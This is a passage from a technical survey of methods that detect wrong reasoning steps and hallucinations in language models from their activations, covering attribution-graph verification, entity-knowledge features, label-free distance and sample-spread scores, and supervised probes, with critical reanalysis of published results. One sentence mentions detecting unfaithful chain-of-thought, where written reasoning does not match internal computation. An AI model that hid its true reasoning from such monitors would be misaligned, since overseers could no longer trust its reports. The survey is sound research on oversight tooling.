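This last stage requires many labels. Zhao and colleagues used generated arithmetic expressions, generated Boolean expressions (such as "True and not False"), and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For the generated expressions, a program checked whether the expression remaining after each step still had the right value. A stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, also judged each step, and they kept only the steps where the two labels agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the stronger model and manually reviewed some of its labels.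 The judge's instructions contained the correct final answer, so the labels required an answer key as well as a stronger model.

Four of the researchers also labelled about 700 steps from the generated problems by hand. They agreed with the judge on 84% of steps and with each other on 87%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.26 with the judge and 0.42 among the researchers, partly because errors are so rare. Most disagreements concerned steps after an earlier mistake, where a calculation can be correct in itself but use a wrong number from the step before. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step in each solution, which removed most of the ambiguous cases but meant that they tested CRV only on finding the first mistake.

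### How many wrong steps it finds

The table compares CRV with the best baseline on each measure.

| Task | Steps that are wrong | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, CRV | FPR@95, best baseline | FPR@95, CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 63% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 86% | 80% |
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 88% | 79% |

The baseline with the best AUROC was the energy score on arithmetic and GSM8K, and the maximum softmax probability on Boolean logic.

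CRV ranks errors better on all three tasks, but on the Boolean task it would be of little use to an operator who needs to catch 95% of errors. About 20 in every 10,000 Boolean steps are wrong. CRV would catch 19 of them and raise about 7,900 false alarms, so roughly 1 flag in 400 would be correct, compared with 1 in 500 for steps picked at random. The Boolean AUROC is also uncertain, because the test set contained only about 50 wrong steps.

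An operator willing to miss more errors can get much more accurate flags. On arithmetic, 29% of flagged steps were wrong when averaged across recall levels, compared with 6% for the best baseline and 1.2% for random flagging.

On GSM8K, the method may be more useful for choosing steps to skip. Out of 10,000 steps, the 95% threshold would let a reviewer skip about 1,900 right ones and 33 wrong ones. These make up about a fifth of all steps, and their error rate would be 1.7%, compared with 6.6% overall. This fits Zhao and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of the graph statistics, in which wrong steps lay within the broader cloud of right steps, but part of that cloud contained only right steps.

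### What the graph adds to simpler signals

Confidence accounts for little of CRV's success on arithmetic, even though the graph statistics include the next token's probability and entropy. Removing the whole group of global statistics, which contains both, lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.896, still far above the energy score's. Removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.883, and removing the topological statistics lowered it to 0.909. The shape of the graph therefore seems less important than which features are active and how strongly. An operator might get much of the benefit from transcoder activations alone, without the computationally demanding step of building a graph, but this experiment, which covers only arithmetic, doesn't test that.

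The comparison with confidence is also incomplete because the confidence baselines use only the logits at the last token of each step. None of them prompts the model to judge whether its step is right or samples alternative steps, and sampling did best in many of the earlier comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues trained two kinds of baseline probe on the average hidden state of each step, and both were unusually weak, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56. On GSM8K and Boolean logic, the probes did best at layer 0, which represents the tokens before the network has processed them. A probe there can learn which words tend to appear in wrong steps but not what the model calculated. Since the attribution graphs come from the same network's activations and weights, the activations probably contain more information about errors than these probes extracted. With so few wrong steps to learn from, a different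 training procedure might have done much better.

CRV's lead may also partly reflect surface features, since none of the baselines is a classifier that uses only a step's length and position. More text activates more features, and the number of active features is one of the strongest predictors on GSM8K. Because everything after the first mistake is discarded, a wrong step is also always the last one left in its solution. CRV kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues looked separately at arithmetic problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators, so problem length doesn't fully explain it. But when Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026) tested reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, no single probe located the failing step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning.

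CRV may also partly detect difficult steps rather than mistakes. Zhao and colleagues tried building the graph just before the model wrote a step instead of just after. On arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.860 with the earlier graph and 0.925 with the later one, so the finished step contains extra evidence of the error. On GSM8K, it was 0.703 with the earlier graph and 0.702 with the later one. A warning that the next step is likely to go wrong is useful, but a simpler measure of difficulty might give the same warning.

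In a follow-up, *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They found that right answers had deeper and more densely connected graphs, while wrong ones depended more heavily on a few hubs. Their trained detector was 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its answer was correct. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, supplied the labels. The comparison favours the detector, which learned from 500 labelled graphs per dataset, while the self-judging baseline counted an answer as right if "Yes" was more probable than "No". If the model outputs "Yes" too often, adjusting that threshold on the same labelled examples could close part of the gap.

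### Why training on one task doesn't transfer

CRV would be much more valuable if its classifier could learn from problems with known answers and then check problems without them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training on one task and testing on another. These are the AUROCs:

| Tested on | Best confidence score | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on Boolean logic | Trained on all three |
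|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.696 | 0.905 |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.444 | 0.706 |
| Boolean logic | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.759 | 0.652 |

Only the classifier trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean logic beat the confidence score. CRV trained on arithmetic did worse than the energy score on GSM8K, although both tasks involve arithmetic. In two cases the AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks at once mostly solved the problem, but that requires labels from the task being tested. An operator with a new kind of problem and no labels would usually have done better with a confidence score.

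Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different patterns in different tasks, but this may be a limitation of these particular statistics. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) built graphs from attention and activations without transcoders, and report promising results on datasets their detector was not trained on.

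Even on familiar tasks, CRV takes too much computation for routine use, orders of magnitude more than probes or confidence scores. Zhao and colleagues present it as a scientific tool rather than a verifier for deployed systems. Smaller graphs could reduce the computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens to get a compact graph for each sentence, although its purpose is to find written reasoning that doesn't match the model's internal computation.

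### Repairing a calculation

If a graph identifies the part of the network responsible for an error, changing that part should change the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the calculation at the start of this section. CRV flagged the step "7 * 14 = 98", and the classifier's most important statistics indicated an unusually high activation in a late layer. They traced the activation to one feature in the last layer strongly associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to that point and set the feature to zero. The model now added 7 to 14, got 21, multiplied by 7 and reached the correct answer of 147.

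They repaired another error by amplifying a multiplication feature. For −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model had treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. After the change, it multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

In the first repair, silencing the multiplication feature changed the step, so the feature contributed to that particular mistake. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show why the feature was so active. The cause may lie in an earlier layer or in attention. A last-layer feature also acts very directly on the next word. The wrong step began with "Multiply", and the only other operation left was an addition, so forbidding the word "Multiply" might have worked equally well.

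Two successes also don't show how often the method would work. A stronger test would silence the feature in hundreds of flagged steps and hundreds of correct ones, count the repairs and new mistakes, and compare the results with silencing random features. An overseer who doesn't know the answer also couldn't easily use the repair. Multiplying is often correct, and Zhao and colleagues could tell it was premature here because they knew the order of operations.

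Guo and colleagues tested an intervention on more cases. In their graphs, wrong answers showed less processing of the question and more reliance on retrieved text. In the early layers, they increased attention among the words of the question and reduced attention to the retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This is better evidence that the pattern matters, but they had studied it in the same set of questions, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

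### Features for known and unknown entities

Other researchers have looked for individual features that indicate whether a model knows enough to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a layer's activations instead of imitating its MLP. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

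For each feature, they then calculated how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse, and chose the features whose worst result across the four types was best. One feature was active for "12 Angry Men" and another for the invented film "20 Angry Men". On 800 entities that had played no part in the selection, the known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745, according to Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*

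Separating familiar from unfamiliar names is easier than finding wrong answers. To find wrong answers, Ferrando and colleagues removed the questions the model declined to answer and looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature, read before the model began its answer, had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active in sentences about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Both searches used correctness labels. The main text gives no confidence baseline for the same questions, so it's unclear whether the feature adds anything beyond the model's confidence.

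Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study how such features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversations, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Unfamiliar names activate it further, while features for known entities suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it didn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features, it named an apparently random sport.

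The same study suggests how a confident error can arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model seems to have had enough information to recognise the name but not to answer correctly. A detector that relied on familiarity could miss this kind of error. The changes needed to produce these effects were large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

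Che and Li examined this problem directly for the Gemma features. Pushing the unknown-entity feature far above its normal range raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. But setting it to a high value within its normal range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. They also asked about the same entities under common names and rare aliases, and the model was 11.2 points more accurate with the common names. Copying the model's full internal state from the common name into the question with the alias recovered nearly all of that gain, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

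These features therefore track whether the model has information about an entity, but they seem to have little causal effect. The finding also raises a question about Zhao and colleagues' second repair, which may have amplified a feature beyond its normal range. A feature can still be a good warning of errors without causing them.

Errors also depend on more than whether the model is familiar with the entity. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented entities, which all should have been equally unknown. The models made up answers more often for relations that a model can represent approximately as one linear transformation from the subject to the answer. Across 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the rate of made-up answers was between 0.58 and 0.84. A feature that responds only to an unfamiliar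 name would give the same warning for every relation.

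## Activation measures that need no correctness labels

Zhao and colleagues needed labelled steps to learn which internal patterns accompany mistakes. Without labels, an operator can describe what a model's activations look like in normal operation, then flag outputs whose activations differ from that description. Naagarajan and Streif tested such a monitor on airline and retail agents. Other methods vary in their definition of normal and in how they measure departures from it.

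### How unusual an activation is

The simplest measure is the straight-line distance from a new activation to the average normal one. It treats all directions alike, although activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let $f(x)$ be the list of activations for input $x$, $\mu$ the average over normal cases, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how pairs of entries vary together. The squared distance is

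$$D^2(x) = (f(x)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu).$$

Suppose the activations have only two entries, with an average of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 1, and no correlation. The point (4, 0) then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $16/4 = 4$, and the point (2, 2) has $4/4 + 4/1 = 5$. In a straight line, (4, 0) is further from the average, at 4 units compared with about 2.8, but it is less unusual by this measure. Each point is two standard deviations from the average in one entry, but (2, 2) is also one standard deviation away in the other.

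Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations. If the two entries have a correlation of 0.8, they usually rise and fall together, so the point (2, −1) is more unusual than (2, 1). Both points are the same straight-line distance from the centre, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 10 for (2, −1) and 1.1 for (2, 1).

$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate for a language model. For an activation vector with 3,584 entries, the matrix contains about 6.4 million distinct numbers, and its estimate has no inverse if there are fewer normal cases than entries. Practical versions therefore keep only some of the entries or add a small constant to the variances.

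*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) adapts the distance for classifiers by computing one average per class and measuring how far an input is from the nearest one. With a single average for all classes, a normal picture of a cat could look unusual because it is unlike the average of cats and lorries. The method measures this distance at every layer and combines the results with a logistic regression. Fitting the regression requires both normal and abnormal examples, so only the single-layer distance works from normal data alone.

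### Comparing a case with its neighbours

A detector can also keep the training cases themselves and find the ones closest to a new case. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a trust score that measures how well a classifier agrees with a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. If a model diagnoses an infection but the patient most resembles training patients who were healthy, the trust score is low.

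Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, give a simple formula for a score of this kind:

$$C(x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\, y_j = \hat{y}} e^{-d_j}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j}}.$$

The sums run over the nearest training cases. Here $d_j$ is the distance from the new case's activations to those of case $j$, $y_j$ is the correct class of case $j$, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts an infection, and the three nearest training patients are two healthy ones at a distance of 1 and an infected one at a distance of 2. The score is $0.135/(0.135 + 0.368 + 0.368)$, or 0.16.

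Both groups report that their scores beat the classifier's own confidence. Mandelbaum and Weinshall add that theirs works best with a slightly different training procedure, such as one with an extra penalty that pulls cases of the same class together, but an operator who monitors a finished model can't change how it was trained. Jiang and colleagues show that, under some assumptions about the data, a classifier with a high trust score probably agrees with the best possible classifier. Even the best possible classifier would misdiagnose one of two patients who have identical files but different diseases.

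Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, developed related measures for a different purpose, choosing good test inputs. Surprise is how much a network's behaviour on a new input differs from its behaviour on the training data. One version takes the distance from the new activation to the nearest training activation of the predicted class, then divides it by the distance from that training activation to the nearest one of any other class. If these distances are 3 and 2, the surprise is 1.5. Other versions use the Mahalanobis distance or estimate how densely the training activations cluster around the new one.

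Measures that compare classes need the correct class of each training example, but not a record of the model's mistakes. These class labels are available for classifiers but usually not for language models that answer open questions.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

As with the energy score, a measure that picks out unfamiliar inputs doesn't necessarily find errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* gives the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. It may correctly label a picture of an ape whose kind was missing from the training data, and it may mistake a familiar kind of ape for a bear. In a test of whether a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures, flagging the first picture and accepting the second counts as a success, but an error detector should do the opposite.

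When a picture shows neither an ape nor a bear, it is novel to the classifier and any label the classifier gives it is wrong. Distance measures should do best on such inputs.

### Tests on image classifiers

Researchers tested these measures against plain softmax confidence on older classifiers. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) trained 100 models on each of four datasets, three of images and one of film reviews. They measured how early wrong outputs appear when a tester reviews outputs from most to least suspicious. Random order scores about 50%, and when errors are rare the score is close to AUROC (in percent).

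| Error score | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 98.2 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| Surprise, distance-based | 92.5 | 76.7 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis | 89.9 | 64.3 | 56.1 | 65.8 |
| Surprise, likelihood-based | 87.5 | 61.0 | 49.8 | 55.8 |

Softmax confidence also ranked errors better than these three measures when Weiss and Tonella added corrupted inputs, though on clothing images it led the distance-based measure by less than a point. They used ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, instead of the adversarial examples used in an earlier study. An adversarial attack typically changes an input just enough to make the model choose a wrong class by a narrow margin, so the model's confidence is low and softmax has an unfair advantage. Softmax was also faster, ranking a set of digits in about 1 second, while the distance-based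 measure took more than 17 minutes.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compares softmax with the Mahalanobis distance on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. It reports the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all thresholds. When CIFAR-100 photographs included unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, this rate was 7.0% with softmax and 15.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. As expected, the Mahalanobis distance did better on some tests with entirely new classes, such as one with digits missing from the training data, where its rate was 12.4% and softmax's was 14.7%. But it did worse on new animal species in wildlife photographs, with a rate of 36.0% against 26.7% for softmax. None of the methods tested beat softmax in all conditions.

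The same study found a reason why other papers may have underestimated softmax confidence. At the usual 32-bit precision, a computer rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. This happened to 82% of CIFAR-10 images with a vision transformer. Keeping 64-bit precision raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.86 to 0.95. A new detector could therefore seem better than softmax confidence only because the probabilities were rounded.

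### Spread across sampled answers

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so methods for them define normal differently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compare a model's answers with one another. They sample ten answers to the same question, record the activations at the last token of each answer in the model's middle layer, and compute a number called the EigenScore:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\ln\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln \lambda_i.$$

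Here $K$ is the number of answers, and $\Sigma$ is a $K \times K$ matrix of pairwise similarities between the answers' activations. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$, where the small constant $\alpha$, set to 0.001, prevents logarithms of zero. Suppose two answers have centred activations of length 1. If the activations are identical, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001 and the score is −3.11. If they are unrelated, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0. A higher score means more disagreement, so it should indicate an error.

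The EigenScore resembles semantic entropy but compares activations, so it doesn't need another model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. These are some of the AUROCs that Chen and colleagues report for LLaMA-7B:

| Error score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
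| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

The method in the second row is the fairer comparison because it also uses ten samples, but only their text. Using activations added 0.06 to 0.07 on CoQA and SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage and the answers are longer. It added almost nothing on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long.

The EigenScore, like semantic entropy, should miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. Chen and colleagues tried to address this by clipping each neuron's activations in the second-to-last layer at the top and bottom 0.2% of a stored collection of values, because they thought extreme values make a model overconfident. Clipping raised AUROCs by at most 0.018, and the EigenScores in the table already include it. Such a small gain over a whole question set doesn't show whether clipping catches many of these repeated errors.

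Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, propose a measure that is easier to interpret. They place the activations of the sampled answers side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values, which show how much the activations extend in each of several perpendicular directions. After dividing the singular values by their sum to get shares $p_i$, they compute

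$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Effective rank is roughly the number of different answers the model gave. It is 1 for ten identical activations and 10 for ten perpendicular activations of equal length.

Averaged over four question sets, effective rank had AUROCs of 0.755 to 0.777 on three models, compared with 0.752 to 0.771 for EigenScore and 0.750 to 0.774 for semantic entropy. These results are nearly equal, which suggests that the three scores measure much the same disagreement among samples. Effective rank and EigenScore use activations, so they avoid the entailment checks that semantic entropy requires, but they still need the ten samples.

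### Main directions of unlabelled answers

HaloScope, the method of Du and colleagues, needs only one answer per question once its classifier is ready. It starts with a collection of unlabelled answers, some right and some wrong. Du and colleagues subtract the average activation and find the directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in which the activations vary most. Each answer $i$ gets the score

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j\, \langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2,$$

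where $f_i$ is the centred activation, $\langle f_i, v_j\rangle$ is how far it extends along direction $v_j$, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ gives more weight to directions with more variation. Answers above a threshold count as presumed false and the rest as presumed true. A small neural network then learns to separate the two groups.

This is nearly the reverse of the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions with a lot of variation. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 1, the first direction is the main one. If we use only that direction and leave out the constant weight, (4, 0) scores 16 and (2, 2) scores 4. HaloScope therefore ranks (4, 0) as more suspicious than (2, 2), while the Mahalanobis distance ranks them the other way around.

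Each choice suits a different situation. The Mahalanobis distance is fitted to normal cases, so variation among them is harmless. HaloScope uses a mixture that already contains errors, and if those errors lie far from everything else, they cause much of the variation. But the direction of greatest variation could also separate long answers from short ones, or medicine from sport, and there is no way to tell which from unlabelled data.

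On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786 with LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 0.622 for semantic entropy. A classifier trained on true labels reached 0.810, but the test set had only about 204 questions, so its lead over HaloScope could easily be due to chance. On TriviaQA, HaloScope's lead over word overlap between samples was much smaller (0.774 compared with 0.760).

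The choice of layer had a large effect. Summing the scores from all layers, instead of using only the best layer's score, lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.786 to 0.658. Du and colleagues used their 100 labelled validation answers to choose the layer, so much of the result probably depends on those labels.

### Changes between layers and patterns of attention

Some methods measure how activations change as an answer passes through the network. The version of HalluShift that Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested in *PARALLAX* compares the hidden state 60% of the way through the layers with the one at 85%. Its score is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so the score is zero if the direction doesn't change.

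*D-Score* (2026) summarises the path of the hidden states through the model in a single pass, without a trained classifier. It defines a model-internal hallucination as an unsupported claim to which the model assigns low internal truth belief. This definition excludes false claims that the model represents as true, so detecting model-internal hallucinations well would be little evidence that the method detects confident errors.

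Attention offers another signal. At each step, each of a model's attention heads distributes weights over the earlier tokens, and the weights sum to 1. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far these weights $P$ are from an even distribution over $T$ tokens:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \ln T - H(P),$$

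where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the weights. With four tokens, even weights give 0, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45, and putting all the weight on one token gives 1.39.

It's unclear which divergence values indicate an error. According to van Dijk, a model may spread its attention evenly because it lacks the relevant knowledge, but it may also hallucinate while concentrating on misleading tokens. The method therefore averages each head's divergence over the answer's tokens and trains a logistic regression on correctness labels to learn how to use each head, so it isn't label-free.

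The trained attention detector had an AUROC of 0.78 with Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts. Semantic entropy had 0.70, EigenScore 0.68 and HaloScope 0.60, figures that van Dijk took from an earlier paper. The attention detector had the advantage of being trained on labels from the same dataset. On TriviaQA, prompt length, answer length and other surface features predicted correctness poorly, so they don't seem to explain the attention result there.

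### Predicting semantic entropy

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids correctness labels by training a probe to predict whether the semantic entropy of a model's answers is high or low. The training labels come from sampling several answers to each question and computing their semantic entropy. The probe is a logistic regression on the model's hidden state. On a new question, it needs no extra samples and can use the hidden state from before the model starts to answer.

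The developers argue that these probes have advantages over probes trained on correctness. One clear advantage is that an operator can produce training data for questions nobody can grade. But like semantic entropy, the probes are weak at detecting self-consistent errors.

### A comparison of 22 detectors

*PARALLAX* is the broadest test of these ideas. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on 11 other models. The 12 models range from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. In four of the six datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, leave these answers out of the prompt. HaluBench has questions from several fields and gets its labels from an automated judge, while RAGTruth has responses based on retrieved documents and gets its labels from human experts.

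Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a text-only control that measures the similarity between the words of the hallucinated answer and those of the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. On HaluEval, one of the datasets with answers in the prompt, this control had an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that reads activations could pick up the same differences in wording, since the prompt contains both answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's supervised probe, DRIFT, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses.

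The control can't be deployed as a detector because it needs the reference answer. Its printed formula also gives each pair of answers a single number, which can't rank the wrong answer above the right one, so the actual calculation presumably compared each response with the reference. The result shows that someone with the reference can tell from the wording which answer is right, but not that every detector uses the wording this way.

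These are the results on Llama-3.3-70B for the detectors most relevant here. SAPLMA is a supervised single-layer probe from 2023, and MIND is a classifier trained on labels guessed from entropy.

| Detector | Correctness labels | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | Needs the reference answer | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
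| DRIFT | Yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| INSIDE | No | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy probe | No | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| MIND | No | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HalluShift | No | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Mean token log-probability | No | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | No | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On HaluBench, the supervised probes reached 0.91, while the established label-free measures of activations scored between 0.31 and 0.67. Three of these label-free measures beat P(True), the model's own judgement of its answer, by 0.07. On TruthfulQA, however, P(True) beat all of them by at least 0.09. The text-only control also beat the label-free measures on both datasets.

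HalluShift's AUROC of 0.31 on HaluBench is further from chance than any other label-free result there, so reversing its score would give the best AUROC in the group, 0.69. But an operator would need labels to discover that the score should be reversed, and on RAGTruth HalluShift gave almost no signal in either direction.

### Where the text and tables disagree

*PARALLAX* makes some stronger claims in its text than its tables support. It states that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main table gives 0.78 for a detector based on activation variance across samples and 0.39 for a probe called PRISM. The table does show that SAPLMA, DRIFT and the established label-free measures scored no better than about chance on RAGTruth, but it doesn't show that all activation-based detectors are limited to that level.

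The 0.78 may not be reliable either. The same detector has an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute to myths that the model states with little variation. That would explain why a fixed rule that treats high variance as a sign of error would fail. But this detector is a probe trained on labels, so it should have learned that low variance indicates errors on TruthfulQA.

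The text also describes several label-free measures as near chance on HaluBench, although 0.67 is clearly above chance. A figure shows the text-only control at about 0.50 on HaluBench and RAGTruth, while the main table lists 0.77 on HaluBench and no value on RAGTruth. The supervised probes beat the control on HaluBench by 0.14 using the table's value and by about 0.41 using the figure's.

Some results also differ between tables. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, a medical dataset, is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in a table used to verify high scores. When trained and tested on HaluBench, DRIFT scores 0.91 in the main table and 0.80 in another. SAPLMA's result is less doubtful, since its score averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models.

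### Why the original papers report higher scores

Leaked answers don't explain the results reported for INSIDE or HaloScope, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that they explain much of the progress reported in this field. Chen and colleagues tested INSIDE, and Du and colleagues tested HaloScope, on answers that the models generated themselves. In *PARALLAX*, both methods scored 0.50 on HaluEval even though the answers were in the prompt, so they didn't benefit from the leak.

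Differences in implementation could account for some of the gap. *PARALLAX* describes HaloScope as measuring reconstruction error, the part of an activation outside the main directions, whereas Du and colleagues use the part inside them. In the two-entry example, the squared reconstruction error is 0 for (4, 0) and 4 for (2, 2), which reverses HaloScope's ranking. *PARALLAX*'s description also leaves out the classifier trained on the presumed labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu mention a re-run with corrected official code, so it's uncertain which version produced the published numbers.

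INSIDE works only if the sampled answers can differ, but *PARALLAX* reports in its appendix that all text generation used a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most likely token. Ten samples would then be practically identical, and the EigenScore would have no disagreement to measure. This would explain why INSIDE scored exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets. However, the main text refers to varied samples, so the appendix may be wrong.

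The tests may also have measured how well each method detects errors in other systems' responses. HaluBench and RAGTruth come with responses and labels, and all 12 models seem to have read the same HaluBench responses. If so, most or all of those responses came from other systems. INSIDE measures a model's uncertainty about its own answer, which can indicate that a question is hard but not whether someone else's answer is wrong. A supervised probe can learn what wrong responses look like regardless of who wrote them.

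Results vary considerably even without *PARALLAX*:

| Source of the figures | Questions and model | EigenScore | HaloScope | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | TriviaQA, LLaMA-7B | 0.83 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | – | 0.78 |
| Du and colleagues | TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Du and colleagues | TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
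| van Dijk, from an earlier paper | HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Some of this variation may come from how the studies mark answers right or wrong. They often count an answer as correct if its wording is similar enough to the reference. On CoQA, Chen and colleagues found that the EigenScore's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.84 as they raised the required similarity. Sampling settings also differ. Wang and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, and Du and colleagues at 0.5.

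Each method looks best in the paper that introduced it. HaloScope scores 0.16 higher than semantic entropy on TruthfulQA in its own paper but 0.10 lower in the HotpotQA comparison. The EigenScore is more predictable, staying within about 0.02 of semantic entropy in the studies that compare them on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. An operator who can generate ten samples could reasonably use either the EigenScore or semantic entropy, and would choose the EigenScore mainly to avoid the entailment checks.

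## Probes trained to recognise wrong answers

The label-free measures in the previous section assume that errors look a certain way inside a network, but on some datasets the opposite was true. Probes instead learn what errors look like from labelled examples.

### How to train a probe

1. Ask a model many questions with known answers and save its responses.
2. Compare each response with the known answer, and record $y = 1$ if it is wrong and $y = 0$ if it is right.
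3. Choose one layer and one token, and store the activations $h$ that the model computes there for each response.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts $y$ from $h$.
5. For a new answer, read the activations at the same place and compute the score. This step needs no label.

The logistic regression estimates the probability that an answer is wrong as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

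where $w$ contains one weight for each entry of $h$ and $b$ is a constant. Fitting it means choosing the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \|w\|^2.$$

The sum is large when the probe gives low probabilities to the true labels. The last term penalises large weights. In the models researchers usually probe, $h$ has about 4,000 entries, and a probe with that many weights can perfectly separate 1,000 training answers even if the labels are random. The penalty reduces this overfitting, and testing the probe on answers kept out of training shows whether any remains.

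If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2 for a new answer, the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the answer is wrong. That probability also depends on the share of wrong answers in the training data, which researchers often set to half. If only 5% of a deployed model's answers are wrong, the corrected probability is about 0.28.

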